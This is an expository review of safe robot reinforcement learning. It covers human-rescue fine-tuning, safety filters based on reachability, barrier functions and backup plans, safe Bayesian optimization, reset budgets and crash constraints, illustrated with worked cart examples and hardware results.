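In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of further training a robot model only on rescues, in which a person takes over and finishes the task. They first fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on demonstrations of simulated tasks such as putting books and mugs in their places, and then recorded its failures. For each failure used in training, a person took control at ten moments around the start of the failure and finished the task. This produced 2,320 successful recordings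 for the further training. The person spent 14 hours controlling the robot and more than five hours marking when the failures began.

The table compares four versions of the model. The last three had the same number of training updates after the first. The test from failure states used 240 new failures from the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, while the ordinary starts covered all five. An attempt could last up to 60 seconds. The strict limit was 1.1 times the average length of a demonstration.

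| Further training | Success from failure states | Success from ordinary starts | Ordinary starts, strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| More training on demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Human rescues | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Half rescues, half demonstrations | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |

Training on rescues more than doubled success from failure states but cut success from ordinary starts by two thirds. A test that used only failure states would not have shown this loss. Adding the failed attempts to the training data, with a critic to weight the actions, did not clearly improve recovery, and success from ordinary starts was still 19.7 per cent.

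Li and colleagues attribute part of the loss to slow movement. The person steered the simulated arm with a hand-held controller, which made it move more slowly than in the demonstrations, and the model learned to move slowly too. Of its 61 successes from ordinary starts, 59 came after the strict time limit, and 73.5 per cent of its attempts ran out of time at 60 seconds. The recordings also began mid-task, so they contained few examples of how to start a task.

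Mixing in demonstrations recovered almost half of the loss under the 60-second limit but very little under the strict one. These results all come from one starting model, one person's rescues and one training run per version, so the loss could be quite different with a faster operator or another robot.

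## Safety filters and guarantees during training

A learned recovery policy needs examples of violations before it can prevent any. If engineers know how a robot moves, they can instead write a *safety filter*, a program that predicts the consequences of each command before the motors carry it out. The filter passes safe commands through and replaces an unsafe one with a nearby safe one, and it can work from the first attempt. It can be a separate module that works with any controller, as in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), so engineers don't have to redesign it when the task policy changes during training.

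### States from which a robot can always stay safe

A filter that looks only one step ahead can act too late. Suppose a cart is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at no more than 4 m/s². It needs 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres to stop, so if it is still moving at 2 m/s when it is 0.4 metres from the wall, no command can prevent the collision. An action can appear harmless and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

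A *control invariant set* leaves out such states. It is a set of states that meets two conditions:

- Every state in the set satisfies all the constraints.
- From every state in the set, at least one permitted command keeps the robot in the set, whatever disturbances occur within an assumed range.

A robot that starts in the set can therefore stay in it forever. The state where the cart stands still in front of the wall is itself a tiny invariant set, but a larger set gives the policy more room to explore.

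A robot can still get stuck within a set of safe states. For example, a rover at the bottom of a pit may be safe but need a hard reset before it can continue training.

### Reachability analysis

One way to find an invariant set is to start from the violating states and work backwards to every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest control invariant set. Let h(s) be the margin to the constraint, which for the cart is its distance to the wall. The program repeatedly calculates

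V(s) = min( h(s), maxₐ V(s′) )

where s′ is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on, and the state is safe if V(s) is zero or more. For the cart, the smallest margin is its distance minus its stopping distance. At 1 metre from the wall and 2 metres per second, V is therefore 0.5 metres. To allow for disturbances, the program assumes the worst one at each step.

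A filter based on V can leave the policy's actions unchanged until V is almost zero, but it must then brake as hard as possible. No other filter for the same cart could safely intervene less.

The difficulty is the size of the calculation, which usually needs a grid of states. With 100 values for each quantity, the cart's distance and speed require 10,000 grid points. A drone with 12 state variables would require 10²⁴. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, add that reachability analysis needs known dynamics, which are not available for a policy that works from camera images. They train a network on a similar formula instead:

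Q(s, a) = min( h(s, a), γ Q(s′, π(s′)) )

This evaluates one fixed policy π rather than the best possible policy. The training data came from about 500 simulated attempts per task, about 40 per cent of which failed. A positive value means that the policy is likely to succeed, but does not guarantee it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also uses learned reachability, for simulated robots with more than 40 observed quantities. Its filter greatly reduced violations during training, again without a formal guarantee. Learned reachability networks closely resemble the safety critic in Recovery RL.

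### A cart that has to stop before a wall

A *control barrier function* is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h. With α = 2 per second, h can approach zero but never pass it.

The filter has nothing to adjust if h is the obvious choice for the cart, its distance d to the wall. In that case ḣ = −v, where v is the speed towards the wall, but the motor controls the acceleration a, which does not appear in the condition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou Ammar and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem affects any robot controlled through acceleration if its constraint depends only on position.

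The solution is to apply the rule twice. The first application gives a new function, h₁ = ḣ + 2h = 2d − v, which must also stay positive. Requiring ḣ₁ ≥ −2h₁ then gives

a ≤ 4d − 4v

which does limit the acceleration. The table shows the result when the policy always requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² towards the wall.

| Distance to wall | Speed | Highest permitted acceleration | Command after filtering |
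|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 1 m | 1.0 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.8 m/s | −1.2 m/s² | −1.2 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | −2.0 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² |
| 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | −0.4 m/s² | −0.4 m/s² |

The cart never reaches the wall if its starting speed is at most 2d metres per second, where d is its starting distance from the wall in metres, and the motor can deliver the required braking. If it starts 1 metre away at exactly 2 metres per second and always uses the highest permitted acceleration, it is 14 centimetres from the wall after one second and 2 centimetres after two.

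This filter is more cautious than reachability analysis. At 10 centimetres from the wall, it limits the cart to 0.2 metres per second, although the cart could still stop in time from 0.89 metres per second. But the braking is gradual, and the filter is trivial to compute.

A robot with many joints has many such conditions. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same type of formula for joint limits and for collisions between parts of the robot. At each step, the method solves a *quadratic program* (a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly) to find the command closest to the policy's that satisfies every condition. For a humanoid with 19 joints, the whole calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

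### Keeping a backup plan ready

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses a *predictive filter*, which searches for a short plan at every step and does not need a description of the whole safe set. The plan's first command has to be as close as possible to the policy's command. The plan also has to satisfy all constraints and end in a *terminal set*, a small invariant set in which a simple controller can keep the robot safe. The robot carries out only the first command, and the filter then makes a new plan. If the search fails, the robot can follow the rest of the last plan.

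For the cart, the terminal set could be standing still, with full braking at 4 m/s² as the backup. Suppose the cart is 1 metre from the wall, moving towards it at 2 metres per second, and the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The cart would then be 79 centimetres away at 2.2 metres per second and could stop within 61 centimetres, so the filter accepts the command. Repeating the command would put the cart 56 centimetres away at 2.4 metres per second, and it would need 72 centimetres to stop, so the filter rejects it. The nearest safe command is to brake at about 0.6 m/s². A simpler filter would switch to the backup and brake fully.

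Several designs keep such a backup plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three of them and compares the sets of states in which each leaves the policy's actions unchanged.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone with four rotors, to fly a figure of eight. The outer parts of the figure lay outside the permitted area, so following it exactly would have violated the constraints. The filter was active throughout training, and each attempt began in a state from which it could find a safe plan. The reward for a step also included a penalty for corrections,

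−α | proposed command − filtered command |²

so that the policy would learn to propose safe commands itself. The table compares this with training without a filter. The highest possible reward was 250.

| | No filter or penalty | No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | Filter, α = 1 | Filter, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps with a violation | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Reward of finished policy with filter | 200 | 210 | 214 | 211 |
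| Reward of finished policy without filter | 222 | 222 | 31 | 211 |
| Computing time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms | 13.5 ms |

The filter prevented almost all violations during training without reducing the final reward. The remaining 0.22 per cent occurred because the team allowed the filter to exceed a limit slightly, at a penalty, so that it could always find a plan. Training with the filter took about five times as much computing time per step, but the policy needed fewer steps to learn.

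With α = 1, the policy came to depend on the filter so much that its reward dropped from 214 to 31 when the filter was switched off. The larger penalty prevented this drop, but the policy still violated constraints when flying without the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports a similar dependence for simulated robots trained with a barrier-function filter. Policies trained with both the filter and a safety term in the reward could reach their goals without the filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter used during training stays in place afterward, so the policy can learn to choose strategies that seldom need correction.

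These training runs all took place in simulation. In a version with random errors in the physics and sensor readings, meant to prepare the policy for a real drone, violations occurred in 6.3 per cent of training steps with the filter and 47.7 per cent without filter or penalty. Both policies were then tested on the real drone with the filter on. The one trained with the filter scored 316 out of a possible 375, and the one trained without it scored 264.

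### Safe sets that grow with data

The three methods so far calculate a safe set from a model of the robot. If the model is uncertain, the safe set has to be small at first, but it can grow as the robot collects data. Many methods that grow the safe set this way use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a range of uncertainty for anything not yet tested. The range is narrow near the data and wide far from it.

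SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, uses such a model to choose the next experiment. Suppose an engineer is tuning one setting of a walking robot's controller and wants the torso to stay within its tilt limit. A setting of 10 is known to be safe. After a test there, the model estimates that the torso stays at least 6 degrees inside the limit. If this margin can change by at most 2 degrees per unit, every setting from 10 to 13 is also safe. A test at 13 shows a margin of at least 3 degrees, which extends the safe range to 14.5. A test at 14.5 shows a margin of at least 1 degree, which extends it to 15. The steps become smaller as the margin shrinks.

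Like the learner that Liaw and Plaut studied, SafeOpt needs a safe starting point, here the setting of 10, and a limit on how fast outcomes can change. If the robot starts to shake violently at 12.5, the assumed limit is wrong and the method will classify dangerous settings as safe. It can also miss good settings. If settings between 20 and 25 work well but those between 16 and 19 make the robot fall, the method will never reach the higher settings.

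Researchers have used Bayesian optimization on robots since 2007, starting with tuning a walking gait. A 2016 study by Berkenkamp and colleagues introduced a safe version to robotics, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026). This version can tune a handful of settings but not the thousands of weights in a neural network.

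In 2017, Berkenkamp and others extended the idea to policies that act over many steps. Their method learns the robot's dynamics and uses a *Lyapunov function*, a kind of energy that must decrease at every step. If it decreases everywhere in a region bounded by a fixed energy level, the region is invariant, meaning the robot cannot leave it. Suppose a state has an energy of 1.0 and the model predicts 0.8 for the next state, give or take 0.3. The energy could rise to 1.1, so the state is not yet in the safe region. If more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.1, the energy will be at most 0.9 and the safe region can grow to include the state.

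*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2017 method divided the states into a grid and needed a manual reset at every time step. If each reset took a minute, collecting 1,000 measurements would take almost 17 hours.

Their own algorithm, SOOPER, avoids both. It starts from a *prior policy*, a cautious policy trained in simulation or from recordings, and limits the expected total cost per episode to a budget d, as in a constrained Markov decision process. The task policy may take action a only if

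(cost so far) + γᵗ Q_c(s, a) < d

where Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the prior policy takes over after this action. Suppose the budget is 5, the robot has used 2, and the predicted discounted cost is 2.4. If uncertainty about the dynamics adds another 0.9, the total is 5.3 and the prior policy acts instead. When new data reduce the 0.9 to 0.3, the total is 4.7 and the robot can take the action.

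The task policy trains in a learned model of the robot. A simulated attempt ends when the prior policy would take over, and the final reward is a low estimate of what the prior policy would still earn. Avoiding the takeover therefore increases the total reward only if the task policy can earn more than this estimate. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the robot to collect data that will enlarge the safe set.

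### What the guarantees assume

Each guarantee holds only if its assumptions do.

| Method | Dynamics | Disturbances and errors | When no command passes the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | known model | within a known range | no guarantee; the filter can only choose the least bad command |
| Barrier functions (Muraccioli and colleagues) | physical model, corrected by an estimate of outside forces | error in acceleration below a known limit | slow all joints, or use the policy's command with limited torque |
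| Predictive filter (Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues) | approximate model | prediction error below a known limit | exceed a constraint at a penalty |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | smooth, with known limits on how fast it changes | random noise with a normal distribution | prior policy, assumed to be safe |

Limits on prediction error are hard to establish. On the real Crazyflie, the largest error was 0.127, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues considered the highest values outliers and used a limit of 0.052. This may be a sensible engineering choice, but the proof requires a limit that the error never exceeds.

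A filter can still be useful despite a small error. Muraccioli and colleagues show that a bounded error in acceleration leads to a bounded violation. If the cart's acceleration can be off by up to 0.4 m/s², the cart can end up at most 0.4/4 = 0.1 metres beyond the limit, so the engineer can move the limit 10 centimetres away from the wall.

All the methods also need accurate measurements. If the cart's sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 5 centimetres, the filter will steer the cart into it. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of poor measurements in a simulation where a robot had to avoid ten moving obstacles that could go as fast as the robot. It succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts when given the obstacles' exact speeds, 64 per cent when it estimated them from noisy positions, and 34 per cent when it treated the obstacles as stationary.

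Even with exact speeds, the robot sometimes collided because several obstacles closed in and no command could avoid them all. It satisfied its constraints at each step until it was trapped. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article about an earlier version of the method, compares this to prey that keeps its distance from each predator but cannot escape a group that hunts together.

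The filter can also reject every available command while the robot is still safe. If the cart is 2 m from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, the barrier condition requires braking at 8 m/s², twice what the motor can deliver. No command passes the check, even though full braking would stop the cart just as it reaches the wall.

### Why stopping is not always safe

The simplest response to such a situation is to stop, which works for a cart but not always for a humanoid. If the filter locks all the joints while a humanoid is mid-step with one foot in the air, its body keeps moving. If its centre of mass has already passed the toes of the supporting foot, gravity tips it further forward and it falls, even though every joint is still and within its limits.

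To stop, the robot has to put its other foot down in the right place. In a standard simplified model, that place is v√(H/g) ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the forward speed, H the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.6 metres per second and a height of 0.9 metres, this is 18 centimetres. A safe backup plan therefore has to finish the step before it stops the robot, because a pose frozen mid-step is not part of an invariant set, while standing on both feet can be.

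Some theoretical work assumes that this difficulty does not arise. Wendl and colleagues criticize an earlier method for relying on an emergency stop that can effectively "stop time" in any state. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a more suitable filter for a walking robot. When a physics simulation predicts a collision, the filter searches for safer places to put the feet, while the walking policy still controls the movement itself. The filter greatly reduced violations on a real four-legged robot in cluttered surroundings.

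### A filter that replaced joint violations with falls

In July 2026, Muraccioli and colleagues published tests of their barrier-function filter on a Unitree H1 humanoid. The walking policy had already learned to respect joint and torque limits in simulation, where violations could end an episode early. The team tested two versions of the filter, one that keeps the motor torques as close as possible to the policy's and one that does the same for the resulting accelerations. The table gives violations per second on the real robot.

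| Limit | Policy alone | Filter that matches torque | Filter that matches acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version cut violations by 92 per cent, almost entirely by enforcing the torque limit. It reduced joint-speed violations only slightly, and the other version had more of them than the policy alone. In simulation, both versions eliminated all violations. Muraccioli and colleagues link the violations that remained on hardware to errors in the filter's running estimate of outside forces, which were close to zero in simulation. The estimate lags when a foot hits the ground, which probably contributed to the joint-speed violations. It also has to compensate for an imperfect model of the robot. The manufacturer's model was off by more than 8 kilograms,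 over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the team could only partly correct it.

The riskier tests ran in simulation, with 200 attempts per controller. An attempt ended after 60 seconds, or earlier if the robot fell, hit itself, or exceeded a joint limit by a set amount. In the first test, the robot received commands to walk fast on flat ground. With the policy alone, 84 per cent of attempts ended in joint-limit violations and 16 per cent in collisions between parts of the body. With the filter, all attempts ended in falls. The median attempt lasted 2.59 seconds without the filter and about 3 seconds with it.

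That gain depends on the test ending a run after a violation. When the team let the unfiltered robot continue, it stayed up about as long as the filtered one. The filter protected the joints but did not noticeably help the robot stay upright.

The severe test used uneven ground made of tilted blocks, unlike the rough ground in the policy's training. Joint violations ended 79 per cent of attempts with the unfiltered policy. They were much rarer with the filter, and falls ended 42 to 53 per cent of attempts. The median attempt lasted 10 to 11 seconds with or without the filter. This was the only test in which the filter sometimes found no command that satisfied every constraint, which happened in about 5 per cent of cases for the torque version and 11 per cent for the acceleration version. Survival times were similar whether the robot slowed its joints in those moments or used the policy's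 own command.

The constraints covered joint positions, speeds, torques and collisions between parts of the body, but not balance. A humanoid that is tipping over can satisfy all of them until it hits the ground, so the falls are not a fault in the barrier functions.

The policy did not learn during these tests, so they show how a filter can help a finished policy but not how it would affect training. They also show that a filter can reduce violations without reducing resets. A robot training under the same conditions would have to restart after about 10 seconds with or without the filter. The filter might save money on joints and gearboxes, but a fall can do more damage than a joint that goes one degree past its limit.

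Training with the filter could also change the result, because the policy might learn to avoid situations in which the filter makes it fall. Muraccioli and colleagues leave this for future work. They suspect that adding the filter early in training could restrict exploration too much, while adding it late might have little effect.

### Learning under protection on real robots

A limit on force can be a simple safeguard for an assembly robot. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a UR3e arm learns to plug in an industrial connector under a force limit that is high while the arm moves freely and drops when the force sensor detects contact. This protects the parts and saves practice time by keeping attempts from ending early. The limit doesn't require predicting what the arm will do next, but it protects only against damage from excessive force.

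In a 2025 journal paper, Liu and colleagues trained a KUKA arm to play air hockey. Their method translates each output of the policy into a movement that respects the constraints, rather than correcting the policy's commands afterwards. Outputs that would push the arm towards a limit have less effect as the limit gets closer. The constraints required the arm to keep its joints within their ranges and avoid hitting the table. In simulation, with an accurate model of the robot, at least one violation occurred in 0.1 per cent of episodes, mainly because the controller updated only 50 times a second and the arm did not follow its commands exactly.

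The policy scored in 87 per cent of attempts in simulation but in only 12 per cent on the real table. The team then trained it for 3,000 episodes on the real arm, which took about 24 hours, or 29 seconds per episode including resets. A second robot with a vacuum gripper put the puck back between episodes. After 500 episodes the policy was worse than at the start, but by the end it scored in 71 per cent of attempts. A conventional planning program scored in 30 per cent, with faster shots. The largest constraint violation in the tests during and after training was close to zero.

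Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received 60 commands a second and started with a prior policy from a simple simulator. In five training runs, it learned to earn about twice the reward of the prior policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. In a second experiment, it started from a policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving and again improved within the budget.

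The car could have hit tyres and still stayed within the budget, because the cost of each contact was proportional to the car's kinetic energy and a gentle bump added little. The guarantee also applies only to the expected cost, and the published curves are averages over the five runs. The proof assumes limits on smoothness that may not hold for the real system, which learned the dynamics with neural networks and estimated its uncertainty from how much they disagreed.

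In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues compared two backups, the prior policy and a hand-written one that braked. Both kept the cost within the budget, but the robot learned more slowly with the braking backup, because a stopped robot gets no closer to its goal and collects little useful data.

Neither team repeated its hardware training without protection, so the experiments show that a robot can improve a great deal while staying close to its constraints, but not how many violations the protection prevented. Both robots also started with a policy trained in simulation, where the worst mistakes had already happened without causing damage.

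## How much failure to allow

Protecting a robot during training can slow its learning, because the robot gets less practice when a filter or recovery policy often takes control. Letting it explore freely means it spends more time recovering. The length of each recovery largely determines which approach leads the robot to learn a task sooner.

### When caution saves time

Suppose two learners master the same task on the same robot. A bold learner needs 2 hours of running time and fails 200 times. A cautious one needs 3 hours and fails 40 times. If each recovery takes D seconds, their total times in seconds are

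bold: 7,200 + 200D

cautious: 10,800 + 40D

The cautious learner runs for an extra 3,600 seconds and avoids 160 failures. It therefore finishes first only if a recovery takes more than 3,600/160 = 22.5 seconds.

| Time per recovery | Bold learner | Cautious learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 h 3 min | 3 h 1 min |
| 12 seconds | 2 h 40 min | 3 h 8 min |
| 22.5 seconds | 3 h 15 min | 3 h 15 min |
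| 120 seconds | 8 h 40 min | 4 h 20 min |

The Minitaur needed roughly twelve seconds to stand up by itself. Two minutes is realistic if a person has to notice the fall, walk over and set the robot up again. With the stand-up routine, the bold learner would finish 28 minutes earlier than the cautious one, but with manual resets it would finish more than four hours later.

D is an average, so a few long repairs can change which learner is faster. With the 8.8-second resets and the one 130-second repair from *Practice Is Not Free*, the cautious learner would be faster if more than 11 per cent of failures needed a repair that long.

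The value of a person's time can also change the break-even point. If a person carries out every recovery, and the lab counts a minute of their time as two minutes of robot time, each minute of recovery counts as three minutes of robot time and the break-even point falls from 22.5 seconds to 7.5. If somebody has to stand beside the robot for the whole session anyway, the break-even point stays at 22.5 seconds, because the extra hour of running also takes an hour of that person's time.

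Caution does not always make learning slower. In *SLowRL* (2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 that had learned to jump and trot in simulation continued training with a recovery policy, changing only a small correction to its network. In its simplest form, the correction to a layer of 256 by 256 weights is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which leaves 512 numbers to learn instead of 65,536. The method cut fine-tuning time by 46.5 per cent compared with ordinary PPO and led to almost no safety violations. The smaller correction may explain most of the time saved, so the result is not evidence that protection itself speeds up learning.

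### A bump, a fall and an accident

A bold learner is the better choice when bumps are harmless. If a wheeled robot touches a chair and needs a second to back away, recovering from 200 bumps takes little more than three minutes.

When a robot needs a person's help after a fall, the cautious learner is usually the better choice, but a lab can also make falls less damaging and recovery quicker. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) trains a two-legged robot to fall softly. In earlier experiments with the robot, the head had taken most of the damage, followed by the shoulders and elbows, so the training weights each part by how sensitive it is. If a robot survives its falls and can stand up in 12 seconds, it belongs in the second row of the table instead of the last, and the bold learner is faster. Hu and colleagues chose their small humanoid partly because it is light enough to run unattended without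 damaging itself or its surroundings. It also costs less than $6,000.

The same calculation can include the loss of a robot, if the lab can replace it. Suppose one fall in 1,000 destroys the robot and a new one takes a week to build. That adds an average of ten minutes per fall, far above the break-even point even if every other fall takes only 12 seconds to clear up. Most falls would cause none of this delay, though, and a rare one would cause a full week of it. The bold learner has an 18 per cent chance of destroying the robot within its 200 falls, compared with 4 per cent for the cautious learner within its 40. A lab with a single prototype may care more about those risks than about the average delay.

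Injury is harder to include. One argument for pricing it is that a robot working near people always has some chance of hurting them, so an infinite price would rule out every experiment, including the cautious learner's. An engineer who buys one safety fence but decides a second is not worth the money has also implicitly set a price on injury.

There are strong objections to giving injury a finite penalty. Enough saved time would then justify an injury, even though the lab gains the time and somebody else gets hurt. The calculation would also depend on the probability of an injury, which nobody knows well, since a lab that has never had an accident has little data on how often one happens. And if the penalty is part of the reward, the robot has to learn which actions incur it. A Lagrangian multiplier rises only after violations, so the robot might have to hurt people before the penalty was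 large enough.

The last objection applies only to a penalty for failure inside the learning algorithm. Engineers can still use numbers to choose between safeguards, such as a fence, a weaker motor or an empty room, and then enforce them so that the learner cannot trade them for reward. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*. They design their method for failures that are "undesired but not catastrophic" and exclude safety-critical applications, where a robot must avoid failure completely.

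Even methods meant to avoid every violation leave some risk. Safe Bayesian optimization, which includes SafeOpt, tests a setting only if the model's whole range of uncertainty lies within the limit. According to Stenger and colleagues, most applications set this range to a fixed number of standard deviations, such as two or three, which often invalidates the theoretical guarantee. If the model is correct, a test whose range just reaches the limit has a 2.3 per cent chance of a violation with two standard deviations and 0.13 per cent with three. Over 50 independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one violation would be 68 per cent with two standard deviations and 6.5 per cent with three. That risk may be acceptable when the limit protects a gearbox, but keeping people out of the robot's reach is a better way to protect them.

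### Training on after a collision

Programs that train robots to navigate usually end the episode at the first collision and move the robot to a new starting place. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a *multi-collision budget* instead, which resets the scene only after the robot has collided K times in an episode. Until then, the robot continues from where it is, with the same goal and obstacles.

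Each collision still counts as a failure. Suppose the robot hits a table leg at step 40. The program stores that step with a penalty of −10 and marks it as terminal, so later rewards cannot make up for the collision. If the robot moves away at step 41 without touching anything, the program discards that step. Otherwise the critic would learn a value for continuing after a collision, but in the test any collision ends the attempt. Learning continues as usual from step 42. If the robot had hit the table leg again at step 41, the program would have stored a second failure.

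Wang and colleagues trained each method ten times in simulation for 50,000 steps and tested it on 50 navigation tasks. The table gives the success rates.

| Method | Training environment | Unseen environment |
|---|---|---|
| Reset after every collision | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Budget of 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Budget of 2, similar collisions removed | 0.96 | 0.81 |

The gain was larger early in training. With a budget of 2, the robot reached success rates of 50, 70 and 80 per cent in at least 36.7 per cent fewer steps than with a reset after every collision. This is probably because the robot could retry a difficult passage straight away, whereas an immediate reset moved it somewhere else.

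Wang and colleagues also compared budgets of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 50, and found that small budgets worked best. With larger ones, the early advantage shrank and the final success rate fell. With a budget of 50, the robot did worse than the standard method throughout training. A robot stuck against a wall can use up a large budget on the same mistake, filling the replay buffer with nearly identical failures.

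A filter reduced this problem by discarding a collision if the robot's heading had hardly changed since the previous one. With a threshold of 3 degrees, the gap between the best and worst budgets in the unseen environment shrank from 9.4 to 4.6 percentage points. The robot still collided 24 times as often with a budget of 50 as with a budget of 2, but the filter discarded 94 per cent of the collisions at the higher budget.

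All of this training took place in simulation. Two wheeled robots and a four-legged one then ran the policies in cluttered rooms. The policies trained with a budget of 2 reached their goals where the standard ones collided or got stuck, but there were only a few demonstrations. The method might save more time when training on hardware, because with a budget of 2 someone would have to reset the robot after every second collision instead of every one. This would work only if the collisions did no damage and the robot could free itself, since the method has no routine for getting it unstuck.

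### When the rule for ending an episode hides a solution

A robot can still drive after bumping into a chair, but a walking robot usually can't walk after falling over. Simulated walking tasks therefore often end the episode when the torso drops below a set height. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, explains why this helps. If a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the ground until time runs out, the penalties for thrashing lower the estimated value of the earlier good steps. Ending the episode at the fall keeps those penalties out of the estimate.

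The height rule also limits what the robot can discover. In 2024, Batra and colleagues were searching for as many different gaits as possible for a simulated humanoid. They sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that a value near zero was impossible. When they removed the height rule, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

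The height rule had kept the robot from learning this gait because every attempt ended as soon as the torso came down. That doesn't matter for a robot that has to walk upright, but one with a damaged foot might need to move this way. Dharna and colleagues mention a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet. A designer therefore has to decide whether a low torso means that the robot can no longer make progress or only that it is moving in an unexpected way. On hardware, the rule may also be worth keeping because sliding on the hips could wear out the casing.

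### When a failed trial returns only the fact of failure

Sometimes a crash leaves no useful measurement. If a robot shuts down halfway through a jump, the height it reached is a poor measure of how good the settings were. Marco and colleagues call this problem *learning with crash constraints*. A trial returns a score and a measurement of the constraint if it succeeds, but only the fact of failure if it doesn't.

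A common solution is to give every failure a fixed bad score. Choosing that score takes expert knowledge, and Stenger and colleagues warn that it can create a sudden jump between successes and failures, which a Gaussian process models poorly. Marco and colleagues leave failures out of the model of the score and use them only in the model of the constraint. A success there is a measured value below an unknown limit c. A failure means that the value lay somewhere above c, without specifying how far. The method estimates c from the same data, and the probability that a new setting succeeds is

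Φ( (c − μ) / σ )

where μ is the predicted constraint value, σ its uncertainty, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution.

The method was tested on Solo, a light four-legged robot learning to jump as high as possible. The program adjusted four settings of the motor controller. Higher jumps need more current, but too much makes the voltage drop, which shuts down all the motors, and the robot crashes. Nobody knew the limit in advance. If the limit is 112 amperes and the model predicts a total peak current of 108, with a standard deviation of 4, the jump has an 84 per cent chance of success.

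The program chooses the next trial by multiplying the expected improvement by the probability of success. Suppose one setting is expected to add 3 centimetres of height with a 95 per cent chance of success, and another 6 centimetres with a 60 per cent chance. The products are 2.85 and 3.6, so the program tries the riskier jump.

The best jump in 50 trials reached 0.784 metres, compared with 0.65 metres after careful manual tuning in earlier work. That is an improvement of 34 per cent when measured from the robot's resting height of 0.25 metres. The program found this jump in trial 26, close to a region where ten other trials had failed. The jump used about 104 amperes, which was below the estimated limit of 112, but a cautious limit of 100 would have ruled it out.

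The rule for choosing trials treats a crash as the loss of one trial, which is correct only if recovering from a crash takes no longer than an ordinary jump. Suppose a jump takes one minute and a crash adds 20. The safer setting in the example then averages 2 minutes per jump and gains 1.4 centimetres per minute. The riskier one averages 9 minutes per jump and gains only 0.4 centimetres per minute, so counting recovery time would reverse the choice.

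Marco and colleagues also compared their method with others on three mathematical test problems with several separate safe regions. On the two-dimensional problem, 79 per cent of their method's trials were safe, compared with about 70 per cent for methods that gave failures a fixed or adaptive penalty. Their method also found better solutions than the penalty methods on all three problems. SafeOpt, which they could run only in two dimensions, had no failures but never left the safe region where it started.

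Stenger and colleagues' review of 110 hardware studies of Bayesian optimization treats crash constraints separately from the question of how many failures to accept.

| Problem | Failures during the search | Information from a failed trial |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimization | allowed | score and constraint value |
| Limited failure budget | allowed up to a fixed number | score and constraint value |
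| Safe optimization | not allowed | score and constraint value, if a failure happens anyway |
| Crash constraints | allowed | only that the trial failed |

According to the review, a program can also handle missing scores by using the data from before the crash, training a separate classifier to predict failures, or filling in an artificial score based on a pessimistic prediction. The last method works with most other variants of Bayesian optimization without changing how the program chooses trials.

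### Moving failures into simulation

A failure in a simulator uses up only computing time. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* points out that simulators can also produce disturbances that a robot must learn to handle but would seldom meet in practice.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, use free resets to make hard tasks easier to learn. Their system, OmniReset, starts each simulated attempt in one of four kinds of situation:

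- The object lies on the table and the gripper is somewhere in the workspace.
- The gripper is next to the object, open or closed.
- The gripper holds the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its goal, such as a peg that is partly in its hole, with the gripper beside it.

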